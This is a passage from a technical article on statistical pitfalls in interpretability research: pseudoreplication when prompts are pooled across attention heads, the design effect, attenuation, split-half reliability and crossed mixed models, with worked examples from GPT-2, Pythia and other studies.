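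Because a head's role score is the same on every prompt, the slope depends only on the heads' averages, and the same factor applies to the variance of the slope. The pooled standard error is too small by the square root of the design effect, and the t statistic is too large by the same amount. (For a role measured anew on every prompt, the ICC of the effects is multiplied by the ICC of the role measure, so the inflation is smaller. A constant role score has an ICC of 1, the worst case.)

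With m = 6 and an ICC of 0.5, as in the mouse example, the design effect is 3.5. Interpretability studies can have far more prompts per head than neuroscience studies have cells per mouse, so even a small ICC can produce a large design effect. The table below gives the design effect and, in brackets, the chance of a false positive from a pooled test at the 5% level. The percentages assume many heads and roughly normal estimates.

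| ICC | 20 prompts per head | 200 prompts per head |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 (7%) | 3.0 (26%) |
| 0.05 | 1.95 (16%) | 10.95 (55%) |
| 0.20 | 4.8 (37%) | 40.8 (76%) |

### An example with 144 heads

Suppose a researcher tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 200 prompts. The role score and the effect correlate at r = 0.04 over all 28,800 cells, and the ICC is 0.2. (These numbers are invented.) The usual test statistic for a correlation over n observations is

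t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²).

With n = 28,800, this gives a t of about 6.8 and a p-value near 10⁻¹¹. The researcher might report that the relation is weak but almost certainly real.

The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.2 = 40.8, and its square root is about 6.4. Dividing the original t of 6.8 by 6.4 gives a corrected t of about 1.06, with a p-value of about 0.29. If role and effect were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would appear in more than a quarter of such studies.

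Averaging each head's 200 effects first, then correlating the 144 averages with the 144 role scores, gives the same answer. Averaging removes most of the variation between prompts, leaving 0.2 + 0.8/200 = 0.204 of the original variance, so the correlation rises to 0.04 / √0.204, or about 0.089. With n = 144, this again gives a t of about 1.06. McNabb and Murayama (2021), in *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience*, point out that when all groups are the same size, averaging is mathematically equivalent to the more elaborate multilevel models.

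The correlation more than doubles, from 0.04 to 0.089, because the two values measure different relationships. The first measures how well a role score predicts the effect of one head on one prompt, and the second measures how well it predicts a head's average effect. Both are valid, but the test of the first wrongly treated 28,800 observations as independent, which made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

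Running more prompts would not make the corrected result significant. With 800 prompts per head and the same pooled correlation, the pooled t doubles to 13.6 and its p-value drops below 10⁻⁴⁰, while the corrected t only rises from 1.06 to 1.07. The extra prompts make the estimate of each head's average effect more precise, but those estimates were already precise, and there are still only 144 heads.

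The correction also assumes that the heads are independent. If heads in the same layer have similar effects for reasons other than their role, even 144 overstates the number of independent observations.

### How alike are observations from the same text?

The ICC of 0.2 in the example is an assumption, and the real value will vary with the model, the task and the output measure. Other data from inside language models suggest that the resemblance can be very strong. One researcher recorded the residual stream in layer 10 of R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, at every token of its responses to 50 exam questions, which gave more than 10,000 vectors. A simple classifier trained to identify which response a vector came from was right over 90% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing.

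The test used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. The split was by token, so nearly every test token had close neighbours from the same response in the training data. The figure was so high that the researcher suspected a bug, but a different kind of classifier still reached 65%.

Now suppose the aim were to test whether the model represents, at each token, that its answer will be wrong. All tokens in a response share one label, right or wrong. If tokens from the same response appear in both the training and test sets, a classifier can identify the response and reproduce its training label. It could score around 90% without detecting anything about correctness. Holding out whole responses for testing prevents this. This example involves no p-value, but the error is the same because 10,000 tokens from only 50 responses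 are treated as independent observations.

Prompts can be pseudoreplicates as well. A benchmark may contain several paraphrases of one question, and a model may answer each of them several times. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups all of these into one cluster because answers to one prompt share its topic, difficulty and effect on the model. This reduces one of its sets of 195 prompt identifiers to 75 clusters. The grouping changed the size of one measured contrast by less than 3%, but it reduces the number of observations counted as independent. The paper acknowledges that one set of its tests still uses the 195 rows, which is about two and a half times as many nominal observations as its rule allows.

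### When the pooled estimate is wrong too

In the cases so far, the pooled analysis gives the right slope but too small a standard error, so correcting the standard error is enough. This is guaranteed only when the role score is constant within each head. If the researcher measures the role on every prompt, a pooled correlation mixes the relation across heads with the relation across prompts within each head.

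With equal numbers of prompts per head, the mixture has an exact formula. Let B_R be the share of the variance in the role measure that lies between heads, and B_D the same share for the effect. Then

pooled r = √(B_R × B_D) × r_between + √((1 − B_R) × (1 − B_D)) × r_within.

Here r_between is the correlation of the heads' averages, and r_within is the correlation after subtracting each head's averages from its values. In the earlier invented table with three heads and three prompts, r_between = 1, r_within = −1, and 90% of the variance in each measure lay between heads. The formula gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.80, which matches the table's pooled correlation.

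The reversal from −1 within heads to 0.80 in the pooled data is an example of Simpson's paradox. Correcting for the number of observations can make the standard error more accurate, but 0.80 is still the wrong estimate of the relationship within a head.

Pooling can also dilute a correlation, which is harder to notice. Suppose the correlation within heads is 0.4, the correlation between heads is zero, and three-quarters of the variance in both measures lies between heads. The pooled correlation is then 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, a quarter of the correlation within heads.

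When each head's role score is constant across prompts, B_R is 1 and the second term is zero. The pooled correlation is then the head-level correlation multiplied by √B_D, which is why 0.089 became 0.04 in the example with 144 heads. Pooling over prompts can shrink such a correlation but cannot change its sign.

A study of written reasoning by language models faced both problems. For each of 20 responses, the researchers had two matrices of how the sentences influence one another, one based on changes in token logits and the other on the legible text. They expected the two matrices to agree. Each matrix had between 1,000 and 40,000 entries, so a correlation pooled across responses would have used more than 100,000 points and had a tiny p-value. It could also have been positive only because some responses had higher values than others in both matrices.

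Instead, they computed the correlation separately for each response and reported the average, along with the number of responses in which it was positive, which was 18 out of 20. If positive and negative were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 times in 10,000, so the 20 observations give strong evidence without pooling. An 11 to 9 split would have been no evidence, since a split at least that uneven happens by chance 82% of the time. But with 10,000 points per response, a pooled analysis would in effect have treated it as 110,000 points against 90,000 and found it highly significant.

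### Attention and risk in a driving agent

Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, report a real case in which pooled and within-group correlations differ. They studied software agents that learned to drive in simulation and whose attention is spread over 280 tokens describing the scene, such as nearby vehicles, the road and the planned route. To test whether attention to other road users rises with collision risk, they computed the share of attention going to those users and a risk score between 0 and 1 every tenth of a second. Each group is an episode, a single drive of up to eight seconds. The study averages attention over heads, so it doesn't show what individual heads do.

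For the agent with the fullest set of training rewards, pooling all 3,676 timesteps from 50 scenarios gave a Spearman correlation of 0.088 between risk and attention. Computing the correlation within each scenario and then averaging gave 0.291, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.125 to 0.442. Benabdelouahad and colleagues attribute the gap partly to differences between scenarios. City and suburban driving have different typical levels of both risk and attention, and pooling them obscures how the two are related within a single drive.

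The average of 0.291 uses only the 31 scenarios in which risk varied appreciably (the paper gives 28 in some places), while the pooled figure of 0.088 uses all 50. Leaving out the other 19 is reasonable because a drive with nearly constant risk cannot show whether attention follows risk, but it accounts for some of the gap between the two figures. Pooling the same 31 scenarios would show how much of the gap comes from the change of method instead.

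The paper also reports that 80.6% of the 31 correlations are individually significant. If those tests treat the timesteps as independent, they are an example of what Hurlbert calls temporal pseudoreplication, because a car's surroundings change little in a tenth of a second. The confidence interval for the average correlation does not appear to have this problem. It is far too wide to have been calculated by counting each timestep as an independent observation, and its width is consistent with the scatter among the 31 scenarios.

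Benabdelouahad and colleagues also reported an average correlation of 0.522 across the 16 scenarios with a correlation above 0.3. This should not count as evidence of a strong link, because the average of numbers chosen for being above 0.3 has to be above 0.3. If the true correlation were zero in every scenario, and the observed correlations scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4, about 23% of the scenarios would exceed 0.3 by chance, and their average would be about 0.53.

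In the same 16 scenarios, attention to other road users was 77% higher at high risk than at low risk, with a p-value of about 10⁻²³. Sixteen scenarios could hardly produce a p-value that small. Even if attention rose in all 16, a test that counts each scenario once and uses only the direction of change would give 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the reported value presumably counts timesteps as separate observations. The 16 scenarios were also selected for showing more attention at higher risk, which would make the p-value misleading however the observations were counted. The usable evidence is the average over all 31 scenarios, including those where attention to other road users fell as risk rose.

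## What does one mean per head fix, and what does it hide?

If a researcher averages each head's effects over the prompts before running any test, prompts can no longer count as extra heads. In a study with m prompts, the head-level mean is

D̄(h) = [D(h,1) + D(h,2) + … + D(h,m)] / m.

The researcher pairs each head's mean with its role score and correlates the pairs. A model with 144 heads then gives 144 observations, regardless of the number of prompts.

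In the invented table with three heads and four prompts, heads A, B and C have role scores of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.10 and mean effects of 0.70, 0.35 and 0.05 nats. The correlation across heads is 0.98, but the p-value is 0.12 because three points often lie close to a line by chance. Pooling the twelve cells instead of averaging by head gives a lower correlation, 0.73, but seemingly stronger evidence for it, with a p-value of 0.007.

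### When averaging matches a mixed model

A mixed-effects model is a regression with separate variance terms for groups such as heads. It uses every cell of the table to fit the equation that gave the design effect. It estimates the slope b, the variance U between heads that the role score does not explain, and the variance V from prompt to prompt. If every head has m prompts, every head-level mean has the same variance around the line, U + V/m. The model then weights all heads equally, so its slope equals that of an ordinary regression line through the means. In the small table, both methods give 0.79 nats per unit of role score.

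McNabb and Murayama showed this match in simulated data with twelve groups of ten observations. A mixed model and a t-test on the twelve averages both gave a t of 2.68 and a p-value of 0.023. Earlier papers had claimed that averaging can reduce a study's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect, by 40%. McNabb and Murayama traced this apparent loss to the test those papers used with the mixed model. That test is too lenient when there are few groups, so it detects more real effects but also produces more false positives.

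They add that mixed models can fail to give a usable estimate of the variance between groups, a problem called a singular fit. This happened in over 20% of their simulations with few groups and an ICC of 0.1. Bloom, Thieu and Bolger (2022) reply in *Commentary on Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data* that this overstates the drawbacks of mixed models, because Bayesian versions largely avoid the problem. They agree that averaging does not automatically reduce power.

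The proof of equivalence does not cover crossed data, in which the same prompts recur for every head, and a table of heads by prompts is crossed. A complete table still gives the right slope, though. If one prompt raises the effect of every head by 0.3 nats, it adds the same amount to every mean, which moves the line up without tilting it. (Heads in the same layer may still resemble each other, and averaging over prompts does nothing about that.)

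### Heads with different numbers of prompts

Comparing heads by their means is less safe when the table has gaps. Suppose a researcher keeps only the prompts on which a head attends to the relevant word, leaving prompts 2 and 4 for head A and prompts 1 and 3 for head B. A's mean falls from 0.70 to 0.45 and B's rises from 0.35 to 0.60. Their order reverses, even though the individual effects are the same, because every head has larger effects on prompts 1 and 3. The researcher can avoid this by using only prompts that all the heads share, or by fitting a model with a term for each prompt.

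Means based on fewer prompts are also noisier. If head h has m(h) prompts, its mean has variance U + V/m(h) around the line, and the most precise estimate of the slope weights each head by 1 divided by that variance. If U = 0.2 and V = 0.8, the variance is 0.204 for a head with 200 prompts and 0.240 for a head with 20, so the first should get about 18% more weight. Weighting by the number of prompts would give it ten times as much, which is right only if U is zero.

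Bland and Altman (1995), in *Calculating correlation coefficients with repeated observations*, weight each person's averages by the number of observations. Their example has 47 pairs of measurements of acidity (pH) and carbon dioxide pressure from eight people. The correlation between the eight pairs of averages was 0.09 without weights and 0.08 with them. An easy way to get the weighted correlation is to replace every observation with that person's average and correlate the 47 pairs. Bland and Altman warn that the p-value the software reports will then be wrong, because the sample size is still eight people.

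McNabb and Murayama find that moderate differences in group size hardly change the result. For larger differences, they recommend weighting each group's average by its precision, as in a meta-analysis.

### Why averages correlate more strongly

Suppose 40 schools have 100 pupils each, and researchers randomly assign each school a normal lunch or one with 100 or 200 extra calories. Extra calories and exam results might correlate at 0.05 across the 4,000 pupils and at 0.20 across the 40 school averages, even though 100 extra calories go with the same gain in exam points in both analyses. The second correlation is higher because averaging removes most of the differences among pupils at the same school, which lunch could not explain because those pupils all ate the same one.

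The larger correlation again comes with weaker evidence. A correlation of 0.05 over 4,000 independent pupils would have a p-value of about 0.002, whereas 0.20 over 40 schools has a p-value of about 0.22. The second p-value is the right one because the researchers assigned lunches to schools, not pupils.

Heads behave like schools here, since every prompt for a head comes with the same role score. The correlation of the means is approximately

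r of the means = pooled r / √(ICC + (1 − ICC)/m).

It therefore depends on the number of prompts, as the table shows for a pooled correlation of 0.04.

| ICC | 1 prompt per head | 20 prompts | 200 prompts | Unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With an ICC of 0.01, two studies of the same heads could report correlations of 0.16 and 0.33 merely because one used ten times as many prompts. Researchers can also report the slope, in nats per unit of role score, which does not grow with the number of prompts.

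A correlation of 0.33 between means is also of little use for predicting effects on individual prompts. If the values are roughly normal and two heads are chosen at random, the one with the higher role score has the larger mean effect about 61% of the time. If the comparison instead uses the effect on one random prompt for each head, that figure drops to only 51%.

The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from a correlation between groups. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) is the classic demonstration, using 1930 census data on 97 million Americans. Being born abroad and being illiterate had a correlation of 0.118 among individuals, but the percentages for the 48 states had a correlation of −0.526, because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate. (A 2011 correction puts the state figure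 at −0.46.) Someone who saw only the state figures might conclude that immigrants were more likely to be literate than people born in the US.

Robinson also derived the general relation between the two kinds of correlation, which is a rearrangement of the earlier formula for the pooled correlation. Such a reversal can happen only to heads whose role score changes from prompt to prompt. Bland and Altman's data on eight people show a milder disagreement between the two levels. Average pH and average carbon dioxide pressure were unrelated across people, but within a person, carbon dioxide pressure tended to fall when pH rose.

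### How noise weakens a correlation

The table above also shows that a correlation between means can be too low. With an ICC of 0.01 and 200 prompts, it is 0.33, although the role score correlates at 0.40 with the effects that would be measured over unlimited prompts. The difference is due to noise from which prompts the researcher happened to draw.

A correlation is a covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two variables. Noise that is unrelated to the role score does not change the covariance on average, but it adds to the variance of the means, so the denominator grows and the correlation shrinks. This is attenuation, and its size depends on reliability, which is the share of the observed variance that reflects true differences between heads:

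observed r = true r × √(reliability of the role scores × reliability of the mean effects).

With 200 prompts and an ICC of 0.01, the mean effects have a reliability of 0.67. If the role scores contain no noise, the observed correlation is 0.40 × √0.67, or about 0.33, as in the table. Noise in the effects makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it, while noise in the role scores biases the slope towards zero.

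*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation* points out that errors can also raise a correlation if the two measures share them. This could happen if a researcher measures both role and effect on the same prompts. If the sample contains unusually many names, for example, heads that deal with names may get both a higher role score and a larger effect than they would on other samples. A researcher can prevent this by measuring the role on one set of prompts and the effect on another.

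A simple way to estimate reliability is to split the prompts into two halves, average each head's effects within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across heads. This correlation, called split-half reliability, is close to 1 if the heads fall in the same order in both halves and close to 0 if the differences between heads are mostly noise.

### Split-half reliability in GPT-2 and Pythia

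Few interpretability papers report such a figure for their head effects. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (Basavaraj and Kumar, 2026), which also contains a training experiment, is an exception. At each position, Basavaraj and Kumar removed only the part of a head's output that points in the same direction as the head's own value vector at that position, and measured the change in the model's loss on ordinary text.

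Basavaraj and Kumar compared this effect with two scores. The self-cosine measures how closely the head's output lines up with that value vector, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Many vectors inside a model point in roughly similar directions anyway, so they also computed the excess, which is the self-cosine minus the cosine between the head's output and the value vector at a randomly chosen earlier position.

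Each half of the data had 64 documents of 128 tokens. The self-cosine had a split-half reliability of at least 0.991 in GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The effect was much less reliable, at 0.795 in GPT-2, 0.419 in Pythia-160M and 0.531 in Pythia-410M. In Pythia-160M, then, the heads with the largest effects differed considerably between the two halves.

Basavaraj and Kumar then adjusted the correlations between score and effect for noise. They reversed the attenuation formula, dividing each observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For Pythia-160M, this raises the correlation between self-cosine and effect from 0.149 to 0.149 / √(0.419 × 0.994), or 0.231.

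However, the 0.149 uses averages over all 128 documents, while the reliability of 0.419 describes averages over 64, which are noisier. Dividing by this reliability therefore corrects for more noise than the 128-document averages contain. Basavaraj and Kumar acknowledge the mismatch and describe the adjusted value as a diagnostic, not an estimate of the true correlation.

The Spearman–Brown formula converts the reliability of half the data into that of the whole:

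full reliability = 2 × half reliability / (1 + half reliability).

A reliability of 0.419 means that true differences make up 0.419 of the variance in each half, and noise makes up the other 0.581. Averaging the two halves leaves the true part unchanged and cuts the noise variance in half, to about 0.29. The reliability of the full averages is then 0.419 / (0.419 + 0.29), or 0.59. Using 0.59 lowers the adjusted correlation for Pythia-160M from 0.231 to about 0.19. The formula is only approximate because Basavaraj and Kumar used Spearman correlations, and ranks do not split into a true part and noise as neatly as the original values do.

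The table below shows the same recalculation for the five models in which Basavaraj and Kumar measured the effect. The two largest models had 32 documents per half instead of 64.

| Model | Score | Split-half reliability of effect | Raw correlation | Adjusted, as reported | Adjusted with Spearman–Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Self-cosine | 0.795 | 0.462 | 0.519 | 0.49 |
| | Excess | | 0.279 | 0.313 | 0.30 |
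| Pythia-160M | Self-cosine | 0.419 | 0.149 | 0.231 | 0.19 |
| | Excess | | 0.189 | 0.292 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-410M | Self-cosine | 0.531 | −0.025 | −0.034 | −0.03 |
| | Excess | | 0.249 | 0.342 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Self-cosine | 0.666 | 0.187 | 0.232 | 0.21 |
| | Excess | | 0.249 | 0.307 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Self-cosine | 0.632 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.00 |
| | Excess | | −0.124 | −0.158 | −0.14 |

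Neither score predicts the effect consistently across models, and noise does not explain why the models differ. Even in Pythia-160M, where the effect is least reliable, noise should shrink a correlation by only about a quarter, too little to turn GPT-2's 0.49 into Pythia-410M's −0.03. The excess correlates with the effect at 0.25 to 0.30 in four models but negatively in Pythia-2.8B, which has 1,024 heads and a fairly reliable effect.

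Adjusting a correlation does not add evidence either. If the 144 heads of Pythia-160M are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the raw correlation of 0.149 runs from about −0.01 to 0.31. Dividing both ends by the factor used to adjust the estimate gives about −0.02 to 0.40, which still includes zero.

The correction can also go badly wrong when reliabilities are low and uncertain. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation based on typical psychological tests, in which the true correlation was 0.80 but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1. More data is a better remedy than a larger correction. Under the general Spearman–Brown formula, raising the reliability of the effect in Pythia-160M to 0.8 would take about 355 documents in total, compared with the 128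 in the study.

One can also avoid the mismatch by calculating everything on half the data. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes, Largely Determine Steady-State Protein Levels in Yeast* uses this approach for repeated measurements of gene activity and protein levels. For heads, the researcher would correlate the score from one half with the effect from the other, repeat this with the halves swapped, and divide the geometric mean of the two correlations by the square root of the product of the half-sample reliabilities. This requires no Spearman–Brown step, and the score and effect cannot share errors specific to one half because they come from different documents.

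A high split-half reliability does not guarantee that another study would get the same result. In an earlier run on Pythia-160M, Basavaraj and Kumar found a raw correlation of 0.487 between excess and effect, compared with 0.189 in the final version. They changed several things between the runs, including text length, and cannot say which change mattered. Two halves of one run share all such choices, so comparing them would not have revealed the discrepancy.

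### Effects that cancel

Even a perfectly reliable mean can be misleading. The four invented heads below have only two different means but behave in four different ways. Effects are in nats.

| Head | Effects | Mean | Standard deviation | Prompts where it helps | Prompts where it harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 on every prompt | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| X | 0.6 on half, −0.6 on half | 0 | 0.6 | 50% | 50% |
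| Y | 0.3 on every prompt | 0.3 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Z | 3.0 on a tenth, 0 on the rest | 0.3 | 0.9 | 10% | 0% |

Head X matters on every prompt, but its mean is the same as that of head W, which does nothing. More prompts would not distinguish them, because with 200 prompts X's mean is already near zero with a standard error of only 0.04. Splitting the prompts in half would not help either, since both halves would give a mean near zero.

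A head that copies words from the prompt could easily behave like X. Copying helps when the prompt contains the right answer and harms when it contains a wrong one. If the prompts include equal numbers of both, the strongest copying heads could have mean effects close to zero, and the correlation between copying score and mean effect would also be close to zero. The head in Pythia-6.9B that pushed towards false locations but true languages is similar.

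Averaging the absolute value of each effect would separate X from W, with values of 0.6 and 0. But this average measures how much a head changes the output, not whether the change is good, and the heads of Geneformer show that a larger change isn't always a better one. It also can't distinguish X from a head that helps by 0.6 on every prompt. It is therefore better to report it alongside the ordinary mean than in place of it.

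Head Z shows the opposite danger, in that its mean seems to apply to all prompts but comes from a few. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal forum post, describes a real example involving a feature, which is a direction in a model's internal activity. Researchers had extracted the feature with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break that activity into simpler parts. The example used the John and Mary task, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. Intervening on the feature changed the results on average, which suggested that the feature was involved in the task generally.

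The feature was involved when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to") but not when it came second ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to"). If such a feature has an effect of 0.6 nats on the first kind of prompt and none on the second, its mean effect is 0.3 nats with equal numbers of both, and 0.06 if only a tenth of the prompts are of the first kind. The mean therefore depends on the mix of prompts the researcher chose.

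The same post gives an example of effects with opposite signs from steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its answers in a chosen direction. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average response changed smoothly as the researchers steered more strongly. But the effect varied a great deal between questions, and on a significant fraction of them it was the opposite of what the researchers intended.

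The post recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean. In a table of heads by prompts, the standard deviation of each head's effects would show that X and Z are unusual, but not why. The shares of prompts on which each head helps and harms would distinguish X from Z, as in the table above. Effects smaller in magnitude than some threshold, such as 0.01 nats, are best counted as neither, because otherwise a head with tiny positive and negative effects would look like X.

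If the prompts fall into known types, the researcher can also compute each head's mean for each type, then correlate the role scores with these means within each type. For the copying heads, this could give a strong positive correlation on prompts with a true answer and a strong negative one on prompts with a false answer, where the overall correlation was zero. McNabb and Murayama mention summarising each group by its median instead if the values are skewed. The median of Z is 0, which describes most prompts correctly but hides the tenth on which the head matters a lot.

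All these options give a researcher more chances to find a correlation by luck. The forum post warns that trying one explanation of the variance after another, or removing prompts until the variance is small, starts to look like p-hacking (repeating an analysis in different ways until it gives the desired result). With ten unrelated prompt types and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40% if the tests are independent. Choosing the prompt types and the summary before looking at the effects avoids most of this problem. If a researcher only notices a pattern afterwards, they can test it on new prompts.

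## Which models and tests handle the remaining dependence?

Averaging over prompts leaves one value per head, but those values can still depend on each other. Studies usually test every head on the same prompts, so an unusual set of prompts affects all the means. Heads in the same layer also read the same residual stream.

In many recent models, heads share even more. In older designs, each head computes its own value vectors and its own key vectors, which help determine how much attention each position gets. Under grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. Each layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B has 14 heads but only two such sets.

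This sharing can affect role scores. Basavaraj and Kumar's excess score for Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 0.24 when computed with the value vectors of a head's own group and −0.19 with those of the neighbouring group. The score therefore depends heavily on vectors that seven heads share, so those heads' scores are unlikely to be independent.

### A model from psycholinguistics

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, faced a similar problem decades ago. In their typical experiment, every participant responds to every word. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that researchers were treating the words in their experiments as if no others existed, an error he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025), in *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*, retell his example of two researchers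 who test the same hypothesis with 20 words each. Both get significant results that contradict each other, because neither allowed for the chance that another 20 words would behave differently.

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, describe a model for such tables. In their example, people decide whether strings of letters are words, and the researcher wants to know if they respond faster to one type of word than another. Each person sees both types, but each word belongs to only one. Likewise, each prompt appears with heads of every role score, but each head has only one score. Prompts therefore correspond to people and heads to words, and the model becomes

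D(h,p) = a + (b + s_p) r_h + u_h + v_p + e_hp.

The terms are:

- r_h is the head's role score minus the average role score of all heads.
- a is the average effect.
- b is the average slope, the quantity the researcher wants to estimate.
- s_p is the difference between the slope on prompt p and the average slope. An induction score, for instance, may predict effects better on prompts that repeat a phrase.
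- u_h is how much more or less the head matters, on every prompt, than its role score predicts.
- v_p is how much prompt p raises or lowers the effects of all heads together.
- e_hp is whatever remains for this head on this prompt.

Here a and b are fixed effects, which would stay the same in another study of the same kind. The other terms are random effects, which have a mean of zero and would take new values with new heads or prompts. The model is "crossed" because every head is tested on every prompt.

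The model has a separate slope for each prompt but not for each head. A head has only one role score, so the data cannot show how its effect would change with a different score. Barr and colleagues' general rule is that a group needs its own slope only if the predictor varies within the group.

Subtracting the average role score also matters because otherwise v_p would describe how the prompt affects a hypothetical head with a role score of zero, which would change v_p's variance and its correlation with s_p.

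### The variance of the slope

Suppose the table is complete, with H heads and P prompts, and all the random terms are independent. Let S be the variance of the role scores, so that the squares of r_h add up to HS. The estimated slope is

b̂ = Σ r_h D̄(h) / (HS),

where D̄(h) is the head-level mean. Substituting the model into this formula gives

b̂ = b + s̄ + Σ r_h u_h / (HS) + Σ r_h ē_h / (HS).

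Here s̄ is the average of s_p over the prompts, and ē_h is the same average of e_hp for head h. Because the terms a and v_p are the same for every head, the formula multiplies them by the sum of the r_h, which is zero, and they disappear.

The variance of s̄ is Var(s)/P. The next part has variance Var(u) × Σ r_h² / (HS)², which simplifies to Var(u)/(HS). The last part works the same way, except that averaging over prompts has already divided Var(e) by P. Adding the three gives

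Var(b̂) = Var(s)/P + Var(u)/(HS) + Var(e)/(HPS).

Differences between prompts therefore add uncertainty to the slope only through variation in the slope itself, not through prompt difficulty. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes the same result for people tested under two conditions. Differences between people affect the comparison only through how they respond to the condition, not through their average scores.

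The table below uses invented values for 144 heads. The standard deviations are 0.2 for the role scores, 0.1 nats for u, 0.2 nats for e and 0.5 nats per unit of role score for s. The three variance columns are in thousandths.

| Prompts | Var(s)/P | Var(u)/(HS) | Var(e)/(HPS) | Standard error of slope | False positives when the test omits s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.50 | 1.74 | 0.35 | 0.121 | 46% |
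| 200 | 1.25 | 1.74 | 0.03 | 0.055 | 13% |
| 2,000 | 0.13 | 1.74 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 6% |

More prompts shrink the first and third terms but leave the head term at 1.74, so the standard error can never fall below 0.042.

The last column shows how an ordinary regression on the head-level means can go wrong. The regression calculates its standard error from how far the means lie from the fitted line. But s̄ tilts the line without moving any mean away from it, so the regression leaves out the whole first term. With 20 prompts, a test based on this regression at the 5% level would be significant 46% of the time even if the average slope b were zero.

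The regression is still a valid test of b + s̄, the slope on the prompts in the study. It becomes misleading when the researcher uses it to make claims about other prompts, the mistake Clark found in studies of words.

### Testing across prompts as well as heads

A researcher can estimate the missing term without a mixed model by fitting a separate line for each prompt. In the earlier invented table with three heads and four prompts, the slopes are 0.87, 0.85, 0.98 and 0.47. They average 0.79, the same as the slope through the head-level means.

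The scatter of these four slopes gives a standard error of 0.11 and a p-value of 0.006. The scatter of the three head-level means around their line gives a standard error of 0.15 and the p-value of 0.12 found earlier. The smaller p-value is evidence that the slope would be positive on new prompts with the same three heads, but it is not evidence about other heads.

The squared standard error across prompts estimates Var(s)/P + Var(e)/(HPS), and the one across heads estimates Var(u)/(HS) + Var(e)/(HPS). Their sum therefore includes every source of error but counts Var(e)/(HPS) twice. Clark's min-F′ test divides the squared slope by this sum.

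With 200 prompts in the example above, double counting raises the variance only from 3.02 to 3.06 thousandths. If Var(s) and Var(u) were both close to zero, though, the sum would be nearly twice the true variance. This fits the simulations in Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, where min-F′ was very conservative, meaning that it rejected too rarely, when either of the corresponding variances was low. They also found that testing only across people or only across words can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended number of false positives.

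Barr and colleagues compared these methods on simulated experiments with 24 people and either 12 or 24 words, running 100,000 simulations for each number of words. There was no true difference between the two types of word, so a good test at the 5% level should give a false positive in 5% of experiments.

| Analysis | Equivalent for heads and prompts | 12 words | 24 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test across people only | Test across prompts only | 42.1% | 33.9% |
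| Mixed model without separate slopes | Crossed model without s_p | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| Significant across people and across words | Significant across prompts and across heads | 6.3% | 7.7% |
| Full mixed model | Full crossed model | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| min-F′ | min-F′ | 4.4% | 4.5% |

Requiring significance in two separate tests looks acceptable here, but these figures are averages over many settings. Barr and colleagues found that this method produced more false positives as the variation between people and words grew, because each test leaves out a source of error that the other includes.

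### Heads in the same layer or group

The variance formula assumes that the u_h are independent. Suppose a model has 12 heads per layer, and the intraclass correlation within layers is 0.3 for both u and the role scores. By the logic of the design effect, the head term is then about 1 + 11 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.99 times as large. Giving each layer its own baseline removes whatever its heads have in common, but discards the comparison between layers, and heads that share keys and values may still be correlated.

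With a cluster-robust standard error, the analysis can still compare layers while allowing heads within a layer to be related in any way. After fitting the line, the researcher multiplies each head's residual, its distance from the line, by r_h and adds up the products within each layer. The variance of the slope is the sum of the squared layer totals divided by (HS)².

For example, suppose two heads in a layer have centred role scores of 0.2 and 0.1 and residuals of 0.3 and 0.2 nats. If treated as independent, they contribute 0.06² + 0.02² = 0.0040 to the sum. If treated as one cluster, they contribute (0.06 + 0.02)² = 0.0064. If the second residual were −0.2, the cluster would contribute 0.0016 because the two errors would partly cancel.

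This method works poorly with few clusters. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and so provides only 12 totals, and the resulting standard error tends to be too small, especially if most high-scoring heads are in two or three layers. Using a t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom raises the 5% threshold from 1.96 to 2.20, which helps but may not be enough. The method also assumes that layers are independent, which is doubtful when induction heads rely on heads in earlier layers.

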